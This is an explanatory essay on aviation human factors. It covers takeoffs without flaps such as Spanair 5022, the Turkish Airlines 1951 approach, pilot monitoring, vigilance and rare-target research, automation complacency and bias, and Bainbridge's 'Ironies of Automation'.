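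The crew had one more chance to catch the error as the aircraft turned onto the runway. The first officer read the final items aloud and said "eleven" twice, once for the planned flap setting and once for what the indicator should have shown. The flight recorder showed the flaps at zero. The display could have shown 11 degrees only if two independent sensors had given the same false reading, so CIAIAC concluded that he had not really checked the display. It suggests that he looked without seeing, although he may have recited the number without looking. The captain could not check the answer because he was lining up the aircraft and had to look outside.

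The flaps had been at 11 degrees on the first taxi, less than an hour earlier. Both pilots therefore had a recent memory of setting up this aircraft correctly for this trip, which may have made the second setup feel complete. CIAIAC does not draw this conclusion, but it does say the return to the stand disrupted the normal flow of work.

The aircraft's takeoff warning system should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles with the flaps and slats up, but it did not. The aircraft left the ground and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the voice saying "stall". The aircraft was in the air for ten seconds and reached about 40 feet. The crash killed 154 people and seriously injured the other 18.

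CIAIAC could not reliably establish why the warning had failed, even after three examinations of a relay that helped signal to aircraft systems whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. A fault in the relay might have caused both the heated probe and the failed warning. If it did, the fault that brought the crew back to the stand had also disabled their last safeguard before takeoff, and pulling the heater's breaker had removed the visible symptom.

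COPAC, the professional body for Spanish airline pilots, disputes the report's conclusions. In *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012), it objects that parts of the report encourage a mistaken interpretation and that the report does not fulfil the purpose of an accident investigation.

### Other takeoffs without flaps

Two American crews had made the same mistake about twenty years earlier. Northwest flight 255, another MD-82, crashed at Detroit in August 1987, and only one person on board survived. The NTSB found that the crew had not used the Taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were set. In August 1988, Delta flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. Its crew had run the checklists and reported that the flaps were set correctly when they were not.

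The two crews used their checklists differently, but neither got a final alert, because the takeoff warning system on each aircraft had an undetected fault. At Detroit the system had no electrical power, and investigators could not determine why. At Dallas a switch connected to one of the throttles had not closed the warning circuit, and its contacts were contaminated.

When a takeoff warning works, the crew can stop on the runway and there is no accident to investigate, so these accidents do not suggest that warnings usually fail. CIAIAC searched NASA's incident reports and found 51 cases in which a takeoff warning had sounded. In every case involving a 737, something had interrupted the crew's normal procedures. The reports are voluntary, so they cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that the events at Madrid were not unusual until the warning failed.

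A crew can sometimes recover after taking off without flaps. In 2005, a 737 took off from Washington's Reagan National Airport with its flaps up, and a tripped circuit breaker had disabled its takeoff warning. At about 100 feet, the controls shook to warn of an approaching stall. The first officer realised what was wrong and extended the flaps, and the crew regained control.

An MD-83 crew struggled for longer to control their aircraft at Lanzarote in June 2007, just over a year before the Madrid crash. It rolled from side to side, at times to nearly 60 degrees, before it gained enough speed to fly normally. CIAIAC traced the silent warning to another open circuit breaker, which had left the system in flight mode since maintenance the night before. The crew later said they had trouble finding the open breaker because its white marking had turned grey with use.

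After the Lanzarote incident, Boeing began adding a flap check to the Before Takeoff checklists in its manuals for this family of aircraft. Spanair's checklist already had one, and the first officer answered "eleven" to that item. Reading the same indicator again offers little protection if the pilot expects to see the right number.

Testing the warning before each flight can reveal that it is broken, although the crew still has to remember the test, and the warning could fail after passing it. The manufacturer had recommended this test in 1987, during the Detroit investigation. The European Aviation Safety Agency made it compulsory in October 2008, and Spanair changed its checklist to require it on every flight.

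### Returning to the list

Pilots have several techniques for remembering an interrupted task. The techniques make sense given memory research, but Nowinski and colleagues call their suggestions tentative, and neither they nor Barshi reports a trial showing that crews who use the techniques forget less often.

One technique is for the crew to decide exactly when they will resume the task and what will remind them. A captain who leaves the flaps up because of snow might say, "Flaps when we stop before the runway." This is better than "flaps later" because it links the intention to something he will encounter. Saying it aloud also gives the other pilot a chance to remember. If the crew has no time to plan, Nowinski and colleagues advise them at least to acknowledge that they are deferring something.

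There is indirect evidence that a specific plan for returning to the checklist helps. Dismukes and Berman summarise research by Dodhia and Dismukes, who found that people often fail to form an explicit intention to return to an interrupted task, and then have no cue to remind them. A specific plan deals with both problems. But Nowinski and colleagues cite experiments in which people forgot an intention after only a few seconds, especially when they were busy. The plan therefore needs a reminder that will still work when the pilot is thinking about something else.

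A physical reminder can help. Some pilots put the checklist card between the throttles, where they will come across it before takeoff. Barshi also describes keeping the card in hand with a finger on the last completed item, which shows both that the list is unfinished and where to resume. This works less well if the pilot needs that hand for another request. Some electronic checklists can show which items remain.

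A reminder has to attract attention at the right time. One pilot in the incident reports started a clock when he turned on two fuel pumps, so that he would know when to turn them off, but the clock had no alarm. He then discussed the aircraft's maximum altitude with his colleague, and when he looked up, the tank had just reached zero.

The taxi light is similarly limited as a reminder. A pilot might turn it on only after receiving clearance to land, so that the switch position shows whether he has clearance. If he always looks at the switch shortly before landing, he will find it off when he has forgotten to call the tower. Without that habit, he has to remember to check the switch.

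Restarting the checklist from the top after any interruption means a pilot doesn't have to remember exactly where he stopped. It also protects against his false confidence that he has already done an item. Barshi notes that some people recommend this, but crews don't always have time and often feel sure they know where they stopped. On a long list with frequent radio calls, they might have to start again several times and repeat checks they had just made, which pilots already find tedious.

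The case for restarting is clearer when the interruption is long or someone else has worked on the aircraft. After the Madrid accident, Spanair told crews to complete the entire Prestart checklist after any maintenance, so they don't have to judge which parts of their earlier preparation still count. On flight 5022, this rule would have made the crew prepare again at the stand, but the captain's later request would still have cut off the After Start checklist before its last item.

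All these techniques depend on a crew noticing that something is unfinished. *Hidden Complexities of Cockpit Operations* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2009) quotes a 757 captain who discovered during the climb that the crew had taken off with the flaps at 1 instead of 5. They had waited several minutes on the taxiway and were not in a hurry. The captain remembered looking at the gauge, touching the flap handle and saying "flaps 5".

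## Watching the flight path

A checklist names the items a pilot has to check. For most of a flight, pilots also watch things no list covers, such as whether the autopilot is doing what they asked and whether the aircraft will reach the next point at the right height. The 757 captain who said "flaps 5" had to look for one number on one gauge. A pilot watching the flight path often has to work out which of dozens of readings matters and what it should be.

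### Knowing what to expect

In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue that monitoring consists largely of comparing the aircraft's actual state with an expected one. A pilot with no expectation can look at every instrument and still not notice that something is wrong.

One example is a mistake in setting the altimeter. An altimeter works from air pressure, so the crew has to enter the local pressure during the descent. Suppose the pilot monitoring enters 30.22 inches of mercury instead of 29.22. The aircraft is then about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter indicates, but the reading looks normal, so looking at it more often would not help. A pilot is much more likely to catch the mistake if he has followed the weather at the destination and written down roughly what the pressure should be.

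The glide slope is a radio signal that marks the descent path to the runway. An aircraft on the ground near the antenna can distort the signal so that it marks a steeper path. The pointer in the cockpit looks the same either way. But a pilot who knows that an aircraft descends at about 800 to 1,000 feet per minute on a normal approach can see from the vertical speed indicator that something is wrong.

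Mumaw and colleagues call this process sense-making. A pilot combines general knowledge of how the aircraft, the autopilot and the weather behave with what he sees and hears. From this he builds what they call a situation model, his understanding of where the aircraft is now and what it will do next. When he notices a gap or something odd in the model, he looks for information that would resolve it, revises the model and decides whether to act. Each action then gives him something new to expect.

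He also uses the model to decide what to look at and when. Suppose controllers hold an aircraft at 31,000 feet when it has to cross a point ahead at or below 16,000. Pilots commonly allow three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so this crew needs about 45 miles. They can mark the last place where they could start down and still comply, then watch how close they are to it. Being at 31,000 feet only becomes a problem once they pass that place.

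### Teaching a scan

Pilots have traditionally learned to monitor by learning where to look. Most start in small aircraft with six basic instruments, and instructors teach them to return to the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, after looking at each of the others. This simple routine keeps beginners from neglecting an instrument. An airliner has many more displays, and Mumaw and colleagues found that nobody had identified a meaningful scan pattern for the whole cockpit.

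Eye-tracking studies have not found a consistent pattern in expert scanning either. Lefrancois and colleagues (2016) measured 20 Airbus pilots on a manual approach, and the four who flew it best spent more time than the others looking at attitude. Reynal and colleagues (2017) had ten 737 pilots fly an automated approach that they should have abandoned. The five who continued spent more time looking at attitude than the five who abandoned it. The tasks were different and the groups were small, but the results give instructors little basis for teaching pilots where to look.

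Bellenkes (1999) tested the idea more directly by cueing inexperienced pilots to follow an expert's scan. The cues did not improve their control of the aircraft, and the pilots stopped using the scan when the cues disappeared. In a later experiment, people with no flying experience learned how the controls affect the aircraft, and they did much better than the pilots in the earlier experiments. This suggests that teaching people how the controls affect the aircraft helps more than teaching them where to look, but the evidence is weak because the experiments may have differed in other ways.

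A different account comes from mathematical models, which predict fairly accurately where people look, largely from how quickly each instrument changes. Mumaw and colleagues accept this but think the models explain little about why a reading matters to a pilot at a particular moment, which is the part of monitoring that training could improve. Their own account draws heavily on interviews with experienced pilots, who may describe their monitoring as more orderly than it is.

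### Monitoring on ordinary flights

Berman recorded 391 monitoring deviations, about twice the number of checklist deviations. In 211 cases, a pilot made a required callout late or not at all. In another 113, a pilot skipped a required verification. One captain was distracted by conversation and did not check the new altitude the first officer had just set. In the remaining 67, pilots did not watch the aircraft's state or position. One crew was so busy planning a route around bad weather that they missed a message about the fuel system.

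Berman could hear when a callout was missing, but he could not tell whether a silent pilot was monitoring, so the 67 cases are probably an undercount.

Of the 211 late or missing callouts, 137 were the "one thousand to go" call before levelling off. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, which would imply roughly 400 opportunities to make it, or seven per flight. They counted a call as missed if the pilot made it only after the automatic chime that sounds at the same point.

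To make the altitude callout on time, pilots have to watch the altimeter closely and speak in the few seconds before the chime. They can miss it because they may also be talking to a controller or programming the next part of the route. If they are late, the chime nearly always reminds them, so they may come to rely on it. This reliance is a form of complacency, which the next section discusses.

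A call prompted by the chime still draws both pilots' attention to the level-off, but it no longer provides an independent check. If someone has set the automation incorrectly and it is not preparing to level the aircraft, the chime may not sound, leaving the pilot who was waiting for it without a prompt. Berman saw no such case among the missed calls whose outcomes the researchers traced, and the autopilot levelled the aircraft correctly.

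Dismukes and Berman doubt that urging pilots to make the call on time would change much. One option, which they say would need study, is to accept that the chime will often come first and concentrate on preventing mistakes in setting the altitude. This seems sensible, since the call matters most when the altitude is wrong.

### Keeping track of the automation

To predict what the automation will do, pilots need to know its mode. The mode determines which target the automation is following and how. Short labels on the main flight display show the current modes. Some modes change when a pilot presses a button, and others change automatically.

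In a 2007 simulator study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens examined how pilots follow these changes. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario that included difficult events involving the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded what they did and assessed how well they understood the system.

The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these failures partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and partly to displays that made the automation hard to follow. The scenario was deliberately challenging, so pilots would probably miss fewer changes on a routine flight.

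The result also shows a limit of eye tracking. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the study as evidence that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it. The paper adds that a pilot may also know something without having looked at it directly, and recommends combining eye tracking with other measures, such as what pilots report and how they use the controls.

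### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the approach almost second by second.

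The first officer was flying. He was still learning the airline's routes, so the captain was also his instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them to warn of anything they missed. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one showed minus 8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter, while the autopilot in use relied on the working right one.

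Controllers had kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet for longer than usual, so it had to reach the glide slope from above. The crew selected a steep descent. The autothrottle then entered a mode intended for the last 27 feet before touchdown, displayed the label RETARD and closed the throttles. The autopilot kept following the glide slope and raised the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed.

At first, this looked like what the crew wanted. They needed to descend and slow down at the same time, so they would have expected the engines to be idling. For about 75 seconds, only the mode label clearly showed that the autothrottle would not hold the speed they had selected. After that, several readings should have looked wrong to a pilot comparing them with a normal approach. The table counts back from when the stick shaker activated, which shakes the controls to warn of an approaching stall.

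| Seconds before the stick shaker | What the crew could see | What they should have expected |
|---|---|---|
| About 98 | Label changes to RETARD | This mode only just before touchdown |
| About 43 | Passing 1,000 feet with engines at idle and the landing checklist unfinished | Landing preparations complete, or a go-around |
| 37 | Flaps set to 40 degrees, engines still at idle | Power to increase shortly afterwards |
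| 24 | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots | Speed to settle at 144 |
| About 15 | Nose rising from about 5 degrees towards 10 | Nose to stay near its usual approach angle |
| 9 | Box around the speed turns amber and flashes | No warning |

The crew therefore had 24 seconds to detect the falling speed before the stick shaker activated. The idle engines were an earlier clue, but the crew would have had to notice that something had not changed, which the Dutch Safety Board considers very difficult. At 500 feet the captain read the altitude aloud from one side of his display. The other side, at the same eye level, showed a speed of about 125 knots, 19 below the target.

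All three pilots were busy during those seconds. The captain and first officer were working through the landing checklist and had just dealt with contradictory speed brake lights. The third pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin crew. The Board also criticises the speed display, a moving tape with numbers. Pilots could judge the speed from the needle's position on an older round dial, but they had to read a number on the tape.

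After the stick shaker activated, the first officer began to advance the throttles, but the captain took control and the autothrottle closed them again. The crew did not apply full power until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at a height of 400 to 450 feet and needed 500 to 800 feet to recover. Simulator tests showed that immediate full power would have saved the flight.

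Accounts differ somewhat on how much to blame the crew. *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation* (Billman, Corry and colleagues, 2025) uses the accident as an example of inadequate anticipation and monitoring, and says that the pilots did not understand the situation. The Board emphasises that nothing in their manuals or training would have helped them connect a faulty altimeter with the autothrottle. Both points seem right. The pilots did not need to know why the throttles had closed to see that the speed was too low, but knowing about the connection would have given them a reason to watch the speed when the altimeter failed.

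Boeing knew about the connection by 2004, when its safety review board discussed two incidents in which a faulty altimeter had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The company concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. This assumed that the crew would notice the falling speed in time.

The airline also had a rule that pilots could apply without understanding the fault. In cloud or poor visibility, the approach had to be stabilised by 1,000 feet, with speed, path, configuration and thrust on target and the checklists complete. Otherwise the crew had to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. With this rule, pilots know in advance what they should see at a fixed height. Flight 1951 did not meet several of the criteria, including thrust, but the captain called "1,000" and continued.

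Such decisions are not unusual. Eleven of the approaches Berman watched were unstabilised at some point, and on eight of them the crew continued past the last height at which the airline required a go-around. All eight aircraft were stabilised before landing, which may have encouraged the crews to do the same again.

### Deciding what can wait

The pilot monitoring also talks to controllers and the cabin crew, reads checklists, reports progress and enters route changes. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that no pilot can give the flight path his full attention throughout a working day, and that telling him to stay vigilant will not change this. He therefore has to decide in advance when he most needs to watch the flight path, and move other work out of those periods.

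The flight path needs most attention when it is changing or about to change, such as during levelling off, a descent with height or speed limits, or the final approach. Berman recorded monitoring deviations mainly in climb and descent, although pilots also have more calls to make then. Pilots can usually do work such as briefing the arrival and programming the expected route in cruise. On one very short flight, a captain slowed the aircraft to give the crew time to prepare for a difficult approach. Another captain stopped talking mid-sentence to watch the autopilot level off.

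Close attention may also be easier to sustain for a short period. Casner and Schooler (2015) found that pilots' minds sometimes wander when they should be monitoring, but suggested that pilots may be able to suppress this when they know an important moment is coming.

Some tasks arrive unexpectedly. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that pilots keep asking whether they are finished with the current task and what needs their attention next. A pilot about to look away for a while should also tell the other pilot, so that one of them keeps watching the flight path. In 1972, all three members of an Eastern Airlines cockpit crew became absorbed in a suspected landing gear fault. One of them bumped the control column, which stopped the autopilot from holding altitude, and the aircraft descended for several minutes until it hit the ground.

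Work is harder to postpone near the runway. On flight 1951, the pilots would normally have told the cabin crew to sit down about five minutes before landing, but they were still doing this just before the stick shaker activated. They could not leave the checklist until after landing. The Dutch Safety Board suggests that the captain could have run through the checklist quickly himself, which would have left more time to watch the speed, but its main conclusion is that he should have gone around.

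Researchers know less about how the two pilots should divide the watching between them. Eye-tracking studies find that both pilots look at much the same places, apart from the attitude indicator, and Mumaw and colleagues think the pilots should complement each other more. Jarvis (2017) points out in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most research has studied individual pilots while they were flying, and very little has examined the pilot who is monitoring.

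### Training pilots to anticipate

If monitoring depends on expectations, training should teach pilots to form better ones. Billman and colleagues built an online tutorial to do this for descents. It showed pilots how to spot parts of an arrival where they might struggle to slow down or descend in time, and what to discuss with each other beforehand.

Thirty-eight volunteer pilots from US airlines took part, averaging about 8,500 flying hours. They completed a set of tests, took the tutorial, and completed a second set two days later. The reported results come from a multiple-choice test with 15 relevant questions each time. The researchers prepared two versions and varied which came first, so an easier second version could not explain the improvement.

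The average score rose from 53.9 to 80.0 per cent, or from about eight correct answers to twelve. Every pilot improved except one, whose score stayed the same. Scores rose by 33.7 percentage points on the tutorial's core concepts, 21.2 on managing the aircraft's speed and height, and 17.1 on communication. The researchers had expected the core concepts to be the least familiar, so some of the gain may have come from learning new terms. But the pilots also had to apply the ideas to short scenarios, which requires more than remembering definitions.

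The study had no control group that took both tests without the tutorial. Pilots may have learned something from the first test, even though it gave them no feedback. Billman and colleagues want to measure this effect separately. The improvement is large enough that the tutorial probably caused much of it, but the study cannot show how much.

Better test scores do not show that the pilots monitor better in flight. The multiple-choice questions in this study directed pilots to a problem and listed possible answers, with no time limit. On flight 1951, the pilots had less than half a minute to notice the problem themselves while doing something else. The researchers also asked participants to write a briefing for a descent, which is closer to real work because the pilots had to identify the threats themselves. Early analysis suggests that the briefings improved too, but a pilot can write a good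 briefing and then stop watching the speed. Billman and colleagues think the most important question is whether the gains carry over to a simulator, and were looking for an opportunity to test this.

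## Watching automation that rarely fails

Pilots can learn what to expect during a descent, but they still have to keep checking that it happens, and the automation nearly always does what they expect. IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, estimates that pilots usually fly with the automation engaged about 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Crews therefore spend much of their monitoring time checking automation that is working correctly.

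Four effects make people worse at monitoring automation that rarely fails. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer of the rare signals as a watch goes on. Rare-target misses can occur at any point in a watch, because people overlook a larger share of targets when there are few to find. Automation complacency means that, because a system has been reliable, people check it less closely than the task requires. Automation bias means that people follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence themselves.

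Accident investigators can rarely tell these causes apart, because any of them can make an operator miss the same fault. Experimenters can separate them by changing one condition at a time.

| Effect | What makes people miss more | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | Early and late in the same watch |
| Rare-target misses | A low share of cases with a target | The same search with common and rare targets |
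| Automation complacency | Experience of reliable automation, with other work to do | The same failures after different experience of the automation |
| Automation bias | A wrong cue, or no cue, from an aid | The same events with and without the aid |

### How attention fades

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he devised to simulate their job. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps round a plain white background for two hours, and had to report its occasional double jumps. In the main experiment, published in 1948, 25 men missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later half-hour.

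Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Much of the debate uses signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a signal from its absence, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers raised their criterion during a watch, so they stopped reporting doubtful signals. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a different task and concluded that sensitivity fell. Their observers had to respond every five seconds, while those in the other study responded about once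 a minute or less. Some researchers have since argued that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly.

Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested another possibility, that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so correct detections and false alarms both fall. In the averages, this looks much like a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Recent studies have tried to measure such lapses separately. One that Hemmerich and colleagues review found a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses as the watch went on, but later studies with the same approach confirmed all but the lower sensitivity. If the later studies are right, people can still see the signal late in a watch, but they are more reluctant to report it or are thinking about something else.

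Hancock has objected that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a tedious watch. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that the tasks are artificial, but they cite studies in which drivers of automated cars and people doing military monitoring also got worse with time. However, a study of people reading mammograms found no loss of sensitivity. Airline pilots have conversation and radio calls to break up the watch, which probably help them stay alert but also give them reasons to look away.

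### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory shows why even a perfectly rational observer would miss more. Suppose a person is checking for faults, and a share p of the cases he sees are faulty. He notices something, such as a slightly odd reading. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more probable that reading is if there is a fault than if there is none. Multiplying L by the odds before he looked gives the odds of a fault now:

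odds of a fault = L × p ÷ (1 − p)

He should report a fault when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. He therefore needs

L > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

If missing a fault and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the strength of evidence needed to report a fault depends only on the ratio of working to faulty cases. When half the cases are faulty, the ratio is 1, and any evidence that favours a fault is enough. If only one case in a hundred is faulty, the ratio is 99, so the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to come from a faulty system as from a working one. An odd reading that used to justify a report may no longer do so, because most odd readings now come from working systems.

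The threshold would return to 1 only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, a miss would have to be as bad as losing sixteen and a half hours. In an airliner a miss can easily be worse than that. But the required ratio rises as faults become rarer, to 999 for one fault in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million.

Observers can miss a much larger share of faults when faults are rare. Suppose an observer misses about 7 per cent of faults when half the cases are faulty, and raises a false alarm in about 7 per cent of the sound ones. In the simplest model, the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of case. If he then checks 1,000 cases, of which ten are faulty, and keeps his old criterion, he will probably miss one fault at most but raise about 69 false alarms. If he raises his criterion to 99, so that he reports a fault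 only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely in a faulty case as in a sound one, he will miss about five faults and raise about one false alarm. This reduces his total errors from about 70 to about six, although he now misses half the faults.

Wolfe's volunteers missed fewer targets than this ideal observer would, although the model is too simple for a close comparison. Their misses were a poor result only if misses matter more than false alarms, as they do in baggage screening and on a flight deck.

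*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Novices and professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

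The criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "no target" was correct. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs in which people seldom learn the outcome. A pilot watching the autopilot may be closer to the laboratory conditions than a baggage screener is, because the pilot repeatedly sees the aircraft level off correctly.

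Mind wandering may account for many of the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who each completed 1,420 online trials searching for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 per cent of trials for 27 people and on 50 per cent for the other 33. On a quarter of the trials, participants then reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare the target was did little to improve their predictions of misses.

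Dewis and colleagues did not expect such a strong result, and they still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well. They also gave participants no feedback. If Caruso and colleagues are right, the lack of feedback would have weakened the criterion shift, so mind wandering would have accounted for more of the misses. Dewis and colleagues measured mind wandering but did not manipulate it, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

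Some misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer, although later work with harder images found that many misses remained. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times may press it again before deciding. The captain who answered "closed" while a cargo door was open may have made the same mistake in speech.

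Rare-target misses have proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long periods of rare targets without feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Simulator sessions resemble these bursts because faults are common and the instructor gives feedback, but the sessions are months apart, and the experiment does not show that the benefit would last that long.

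### Relying on a dependable system

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who, unlike those in Mackworth's and Wolfe's experiments, had automation to rely on. In their first experiment, 24 people used a simple computer flight simulation. They kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The automation sometimes missed a fault, and the participant then had to correct it.

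The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught 33 per cent of the automation's failures, while those with changing reliability caught 82 per cent.

A second experiment, with 16 people, removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, participants caught nearly all the failures, whatever the pattern of reliability. This is a good reason to distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement, because participants could detect failures over the same length of time when no other tasks competed for their attention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) reports that people's minds wandered about as much whether the automation was reliable or not, which also separates complacency from daydreaming.

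In the 1993 experiment, consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. When reliability was constant, the automation corrected about 88 per cent of faults for some participants and only 56 per cent for others, yet both groups did badly. Later studies have found that the level matters too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites one in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. It also cites evidence that experts become complacent as well as novices.

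These detection rates do not apply directly to a cockpit. Even the better system in the 1993 experiment missed one fault in eight, and participants saw the automation fail repeatedly in a single session. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, and a pilot may go through a whole career without seeing a particular failure.

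### How often an ideal observer would check

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to how researchers identify complacency. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if he divides his attention perfectly. A missed failure therefore proves complacency only if he checked less often than an ideal observer would have.

A simple calculation shows what the ideal depends on. Suppose there are r failures per minute, each check costs c in neglected work, and an unnoticed failure costs d for every minute it lasts. A person who checks every T minutes notices a failure T ÷ 2 minutes late on average, so his total cost per minute is

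c ÷ T + (r × d × T) ÷ 2

This is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (r × d))

If c is 1, d is 50 and the automation fails once every 100 minutes, the ideal observer should check every two minutes. If failures become a hundred times rarer, he should check every 20 minutes. These values of c and d are invented, but whatever their values, the ideal observer checks a more reliable system less often. If an experimenter allows five minutes to respond, an observer who checks every 20 minutes will miss three quarters of the failures.

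*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* says that definitions of complacency generally include Moray and Inagaki's condition, but researchers have often inferred complacency from missed or late responses alone. The 1993 experiment has this weakness. The people with changing automation caught far more failures, but they may have checked too often, at the expense of their other tasks. The detection rates do not show which group's checking was closer to ideal.

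To settle the question, an experimenter would have to record every check, for example by hiding each reading until the participant opens it. Participants would also need to know how often the automation fails, and to win or lose points for each task, so that the experimenter could calculate the ideal rate of checking. If they checked less often than that, and the gap grew during a long run without failures, they would be complacent. If they stayed close to the ideal rate, they would have missed failures because they had other work to do. A control group watching a non-automated process that failed equally often would show whether the automation itself made a difference.

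Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close to this design with a simulated life-support system. An automatic aid diagnosed faults, and participants had to open each reading they wanted to see. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants tended to open fewer than they needed, but those who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked more thoroughly. Incomplete checking is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure is. Still, complete verification is a demanding standard, and someone who weighed the time and effort of each check might sensibly have skipped some.

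### Following an automated cue

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges to monitor. Some students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always accurate, while the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Researchers call a failure to respond to an unannounced event an error of omission, and a wrong action taken because the aid recommended it an error of commission. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

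Errors of omission overlap with complacency, since a student who relied on the aid had less reason to look at the gauges. A pilot who waits for the altitude chime before making the "one thousand to go" call likewise assumes that no call is due until the chime sounds. Errors of commission are harder to explain as a sensible division of attention, because the aid had just directed the student to a particular problem and an accurate gauge showed that its advice was wrong. But following an aid that is nearly always right saves effort, and a mistake in the simulation harmed nobody.

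Professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots, each alone in a simulator, with a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who responded to the warning shut down the engine, although the other engine indications were normal. Many of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there, so they would sincerely report that they had checked.

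### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

All these experiments begin with a person whose job is to watch a machine. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the job itself is badly designed. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but also about aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate as much as they can, partly because they regard human operators as unreliable.
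2. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not automate. The main ones are to monitor the automation and to take over if it fails.
3. People are bad at monitoring a display on which little happens. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's finding that detection falls within about half an hour.
4. Operators lose skills they do not use. This applies to controlling the process by hand and to the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Someone who has only been watching also has a poorer understanding of what the process is doing at that moment.
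5. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than normal operation would require.

Automation leaves operators to monitor the system, which people do badly, and takes away the practice they need for emergencies. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice. Adding an alarm does not fully solve the monitoring problem, since someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.

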